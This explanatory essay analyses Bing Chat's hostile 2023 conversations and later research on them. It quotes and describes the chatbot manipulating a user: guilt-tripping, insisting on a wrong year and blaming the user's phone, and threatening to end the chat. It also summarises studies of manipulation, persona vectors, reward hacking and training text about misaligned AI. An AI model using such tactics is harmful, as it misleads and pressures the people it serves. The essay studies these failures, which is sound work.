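Mehdi told NPR that a laboratory can reveal only so much and that a company has to test with customers. He described the bad conversations as "literally a handful of examples" among the million testers Bing had by then. His claim that there were only a handful has little support without a count of the hostile conversations that nobody published.

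The first claim has merit, because before the launch there were no articles about Bing Chat's leaked rules or its mistakes, so testers could not have seen how it responded to finding them. Narayanan himself accepted that a company trying to anticipate every interaction might lose to its competitors, and that it was "very unclear" where to draw the line. But the *Avatar* exchange did not depend on press coverage. A tester could have found that fault by asking about a recent film and then correcting the date, and Deepa Gupta had reported much the same rudeness in November.

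Some AI safety researchers thought the episode mattered beyond Microsoft. On 15 February, Evan Hubinger posted a collection of the exchanges, titled "Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned", on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for such researchers. He thought the examples were worse than those people had obtained from ChatGPT by deliberately bypassing its safeguards. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time that a system with access to the internet was threatening its users and failing in ways that nobody understood. He expected competition between companies to produce more capable systems of the same kind.

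Hubinger's title is hard to dispute under the broadest definition of alignment. *Alignment of Language Agents*, a 2021 paper by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues from the AI company DeepMind, describes alignment as getting a system to behave "in accordance with what a human wants". Microsoft had conceded that the chatbot wrote in "a style we didn't intend".

That definition also covers many ordinary software faults. This one deserves more serious attention because Kenton and colleagues had warned two years earlier that developers' mistakes could lead a language model to deceive or manipulate people, and that a system could do harm even if it produced only text. Leahy's fear also depends on the fault persisting as models improve. The transcripts can't show whether it will. A better model might have got the date right and never started the argument, or it might have argued for the wrong date more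 persuasively.

At the end of February, Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about AI risk on his blog Cold Takes, was disturbed that companies were racing to build larger models while knowing so little about what went on inside them, and that there was still no clear explanation of Bing Chat's behaviour. He did not regard the chatbot itself as a catastrophic danger.

### Whether "liar" and "manipulative" fit

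Lying usually requires the speaker to believe a statement is false and, on most accounts, to intend to deceive. In the *Avatar* exchange, Bing Chat already had the correct date in its context, but nobody showed that it was still treating 2023 as the true year when it wrote the opposite, as calling its later statements lies would require. Willison went further and argued that language models have no concept of truth, only of how to complete a sentence plausibly, which would mean that the word "liar" could never apply to one.

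Kenton and colleagues avoid the question of belief. On their definition, a system deceives someone when three things hold:

1. The person receives a message from the system, or the system withholds one.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system and that would make sense if a certain claim were true.
3. The claim is false.

They suggest measuring "benefit" by the objective developers set in training or by one inferred from the system's later behaviour. If a false statement brings the system no benefit, they class it as an error. Curious_Evolver never believed or acted on the claim that it was 2022, so the exchange does not meet the second condition, and "liar" is the wrong word by this test too.

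"Manipulative" fits Bing Chat better than "liar". Kenton and colleagues again require no intent, but the person's response must benefit the system and come about in one of three ways: the system bypassed the person's reasoning, left them with a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or pressured them by imposing a penalty for not complying. Their examples of possible tactics include guilt-tripping people, making them doubt their own judgment, and threatening to stop interacting with them. Bing Chat did all three when it told the user, "You have not been a good user", blamed the user's phone for showing the right year, and threatened to end the conversation unless the user chose one of its three options.

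It is less clear that the tactics worked. The user went from correcting Bing Chat to asking, "how can i help you believe me", but may have done so under pressure or just out of curiosity about what it would write next. There is no evidence that this served any objective Microsoft or OpenAI had trained into the model. The exchange therefore shows manipulative tactics but does not establish manipulation under the strict definition.

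In ordinary English, we call a person manipulative for trying to make others feel guilty, whether or not anyone gives in. In that sense, the headline's word "manipulative" describes Bing Chat's messages fairly. It is misleading only if readers take it to mean that Bing Chat had a plan.

Benj Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter whom Bing Chat had called an enemy, repeated the headline's charges of lying and manipulation but blamed Microsoft. In remarks that Willison (2023) quoted on 16 February, he called it unethical to "give a superhuman liar the authority of a $1 trillion company". He considered it manipulative to give people the impression that Bing Chat had human-like feelings. That criticism applies whatever the model believed or wanted, because Microsoft chose to release a search engine that wrote "I feel sad" and put a smiling face after its insults.

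## Why Bing Chat behaved this way: explanations from 2023 to 2026

Microsoft said that very long conversations confused the model, but this didn't explain the replies that turned hostile early. Outsiders suggested other causes: the model's training text, the conversation it was continuing, and the fine-tuning it had or hadn't received. These explanations can all be true at once.

### Quarrels and science fiction in the training text

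The Verge's article offered the simplest explanation. As TheFutureParty's *People love Bing’s unhinged behavior* retold it, Bing had learned from internet text, including science-fiction stories and moody blog posts, and would remix this material if a user steered it that way. Willison similarly attributed the lost-memory conversation to a model that had "absorbed far too much schlocky science fiction".

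This explanation fits the lost memory and the webcam story, where the user's question invited drama. Stories about machines that resent their makers are common, and a model trained to predict text will have learned their patterns. The explanation fits the *Avatar* exchange less well, because a person asking for cinema times isn't steering a chatbot towards science fiction. The web is also full of quarrels, but it has plenty of polite customer service replies too, so the quarrels alone don't explain why Bing argued with the user.

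This explanation also doesn't account for ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained on large amounts of web text too. ChatGPT had been public since the end of November, and Willison pointed out that in all that time it had produced nothing like the range of weird screenshots that Bing Chat produced in a few days. OpenAI hasn't published the full training data for either model, so the two sets of text may have differed, but it's hard to believe that only one contained arguments and robot stories. Web text explains how a model could write such replies, but something else has to explain why Bing Chat wrote them so much more readily than ChatGPT.

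### How one false statement could lead to the next

A second explanation starts from the context. Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI has seen how likely the model considered each possible reply, so any step-by-step account of the *Avatar* exchange is a reconstruction from the transcript. A plausible one goes like this:

1. The model's training text ended in 2021, when the film was still to come. Drawing on that text, or on an old web page in its search results, the model writes that the film is not yet out.
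2. The user asks for the date, and Bing Chat gives it correctly. The context now contains a film that will open in December 2022 and a conversation taking place in February 2023.
3. The user points out the contradiction. Bing Chat can take back what it wrote about the film or what it wrote about the year. Changing the year lets its answer to the original question stand, and it writes that the year is 2022.
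4. The user's phone shows 2023. In a world where the year really is 2022, a phone like that has a fault, so wrong settings or a virus become reasonable things to suggest.
5. The user keeps disagreeing. The context is now a long argument in which neither side gives way, and people in such arguments usually get annoyed. A complaint about wasted time becomes a likelier continuation than another friendly explanation.
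6. The complaints become part of the context, and the model builds on them.

Bing Chat's wording supports this account. When the user wrote "trust me on this one", Bing Chat repeated the phrase in its reply. Its last three replies all contain "You have not been a good user" and "I have been a good Bing", the kind of repetition to expect from a model continuing its own earlier text.

While trying to make peace, the user offered reasons to believe "why it is 2022", presumably meaning 2023. Taken literally, the message agreed with Bing Chat, but Bing Chat still rejected the offer and called the user wrong and confused. The model may have corrected for the mistake, as a human reader would, but its reply also looks like a continuation of the quarrel regardless of what the user had just written.

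The context explains fairly well how the dispute grew once Bing Chat had refused to back down, but not why it refused in the first place, or why questions about its press coverage could make it hostile within a couple of prompts. ChatGPT also continued a transcript, and when a customer complains, an apology is at least as natural a continuation as a defence. Bing Chat even apologised at the third step, though for the statement that had been correct.

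### Written rules or human feedback

Willison had assumed that Microsoft trained Bing Chat with RLHF, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT. The long list of leaked rules made him wonder whether Microsoft had instead just described how the chatbot should behave and attached the description to a new OpenAI model. He suggested, half joking, that the instruction to give "entertaining and engaging" replies might explain everything.

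Unlike the other two explanations, this one would account for the difference from ChatGPT. But the rules are weak evidence for it, because a company can both fine-tune a model and give it written instructions. All three conversations that Willison copied out contain smiling or sad faces, and the leaked rules include no instruction to use them. This counts against the idea that Microsoft used instructions alone. The habit may have come from fine-tuning, or from sample conversations in a part of the context that the leak didn't include.

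Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposed a fuller explanation. In Willison's summary, OpenAI had licensed an advanced model to Microsoft without the RLHF work that went into ChatGPT, and Microsoft had rushed it out to get ahead of Google. Gwern suspected that OpenAI wouldn't have wanted to hand over years of user feedback, which he called its "crown jewels", and that Microsoft therefore had to do whatever fine-tuning it could in the time available. Willison said this matched some of his own suspicions.

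Some of it turned out to be right, since the model was an early GPT-4. OpenAI has said it spent six months refining GPT-4 with human feedback before releasing it in March, and Microsoft had first received the model the previous summer, when that work had barely begun. Microsoft could have adopted OpenAI's improvements before February, but nobody has shown whether it did.

The evidence that Microsoft rushed Bing Chat is stronger than the evidence about how the model was trained. Microsoft had brought its launch event forward, and OpenAI reportedly warned the company about Bing Chat before it came out. Roach later judged that the warnings "held water". A rumour posted in a comment under Hubinger's *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* is much weaker evidence. The commenter said an anonymous source had told them that Parakhin was responsible for rushing the deployment and that the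 model was not GPT-4. The second claim was false, which is a good reason not to rely on the first.

No public statement by Parakhin, Ribas or Scott seems to confirm or refute either guess. Parakhin came closest in February 2023, when he tweeted that the hostility was a surprise and that his team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and responsible AI. This suggests that nobody had prioritized how the chatbot behaved in an argument, but it doesn't show how Microsoft trained it.

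Fine-tuning is still the most promising explanation for why Bing Chat behaved differently from ChatGPT, because its purpose is to make a model much more likely to give some replies than others. But Bing Chat also had a newer model, live search results and different instructions, and any of these could have contributed.

### Measuring a trait inside a model

Later researchers could not experiment on Bing's 2023 model because Microsoft never released its weights. They have tested similar explanations on other models, and the results show what can happen in a language model without establishing why Bing behaved as it did.

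In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, introduced persona vectors, a way to find a character trait in a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the method. It starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language, such as a tendency to be hostile. An automatic procedure then collects the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in two groups: one where the trait is present and one where it is absent. The persona vector *v* is the difference between the averages:

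*v* = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

Researchers can then change the trait without retraining the model by adding a multiple of the vector, α*v*, to the model's activations as it writes. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. They can also measure how strongly the trait is showing without changing the activations. A later group applied the same approach to the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality, with a vector for each end of each trait, and found that the vectors could be combined.

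This could separate two of the explanations for the *Avatar* exchange, but only Microsoft and OpenAI could try it, and only if they have kept the original model. If the argument itself produced the hostility, the measurement should start low and climb as the user keeps disagreeing. If fine-tuning had left the model with a touchy character, the measurement should already be high when the user asks about the film. If both are true, it should start high and climb further.

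### Whether newer models double down

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models, the oldest from July 2023, for manipulation in conversation. They gave each model the same 1,000 invented situations, in which someone wanted advice on matters such as a purchase, a life decision or an emotional problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the person asking, using a written profile that included psychological weaknesses. GPT-4o then scored each of the 13,000 four-turn conversations from 0 to 10 on fifteen manipulation strategies, and human annotators also scored 1,680 of the conversations.

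Two of the strategies, "doubling down" and "fact denial", closely resemble the argument about the year, but neither appeared in any of the 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues think this is probably because RLHF and safety training strongly penalise such open confrontation. The models relied more on subtler methods. Flattering feedback was among the most frequent, with an average score above 3, and deliberate vagueness scored between 2 and 3.

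If Yue and colleagues are right about the reason, the result fits the theory that Bing Chat had too little of this training. But the zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the situations were mostly dilemmas without a clear right answer, which gave a model few chances to insist on a plain factual error like the wrong year. Four turns is also short, since Bing Chat only complained about wasted time after the user's eighth message. A closer test would begin with a model that has just made a factual mistake and have the user correct it repeatedly.

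Another experiment in the paper bears on Willison's theory about written rules. Yue and colleagues gave two models hidden instructions to pursue a goal, such as steering the user towards one option or keeping the conversation going. In other runs, they told the models to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, the instructions to pursue a goal raised the average score for emotional blackmail by 0.36 points, and the instructions to respect autonomy lowered it by 1.03. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, neither kind of instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user kept an independent judgment.

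So the same kind of instruction can affect one model a good deal and another very little. Yue and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's steadiness to stronger alignment. If they are right, a line asking for engaging replies might have been harmless in a thoroughly fine-tuned model but still have pushed Bing Chat towards drama. The experiment didn't test a line like Microsoft's, so this remains a possibility.

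### Whether text about bad AI makes bad AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the science-fiction explanation more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four language models from scratch and varied what the training text contained about AI. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with passages about evil non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus many artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

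The researchers then described situations to each model and had it pick one of two actions. The misaligned action always offered the AI something useful, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. Some questions covered the same situations as the artificial documents, and others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
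|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the usual discussion of AI made the models choose better, which supports the idea that such text affects behaviour. Adding stories about good AI had the largest effect, while adding more stories about bad AI had much less. The bad AI stories raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% on situations they covered and did not raise it on the textbook questions. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the models had little preference either way at both rates.

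Tice and colleagues also gave all four models the same fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that fine-tuning may remove a bad behavior more easily if the model has already learned it clearly. When they added the stories in other ways, though, the harm lasted after fine-tuning.

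These models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Picking the selfish option in a questionnaire is also very different from insulting someone over a film. The results make it plausible that robot stories made Bing's model somewhat more likely to play the part of a resentful machine, but they also suggest that fine-tuning can counteract much of this effect.

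Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning can also worsen a model's behaviour by bringing out a whole character. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by cheating at the task. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated ways. After ordinary safety training, they behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks. The misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added training text that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad.

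The text the models had read about cheats thus affected what they learned from cheating. Something similar could have happened at Microsoft without anybody rewarding rudeness. If fine-tuning favoured a confident chatbot with a lot of personality, the closest character in the web text may also have been unable to bear correction. There is no direct evidence for this, but it would explain how the web text and the fine-tuning together produced Bing's behaviour.

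### Sydney in later models

The coverage of Bing Chat then became web text too. In 2024, Gwern reported in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that people were getting Sydney-like output from other companies' models. The most striking samples came from the base version of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, which had not been fine-tuned as a chatbot. Kevin Roose described a similar case in a column that Longreads excerpted. A user had asked a version of Llama 3 how it felt about Roose "these days", and it produced several bitter paragraphs that ended, "I hate Kevin Roose."

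Meta had nothing to do with Bing, so its models most likely picked up the Sydney character from articles and posts about the 2023 episode. A base model continues whatever document it is given, and a question to a chatbot about Kevin Roose looks very much like the start of a document about Sydney. So the finding doesn't show that the models would behave like Sydney when asked about something unrelated, such as cinema times.

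Gwern expected the character to survive in other leading models too, hidden by fine-tuning and difficult to bring out. He admitted that bringing it out might take prompts so elaborate that others would say the prompts had created it, which makes his prediction hard to check. Tice and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, since extra text about bad AI had only a small effect in their main experiment and fine-tuning reversed that effect. Articles about Sydney also can't explain how Bing behaved in February 2023, because its model had finished training before any were written.
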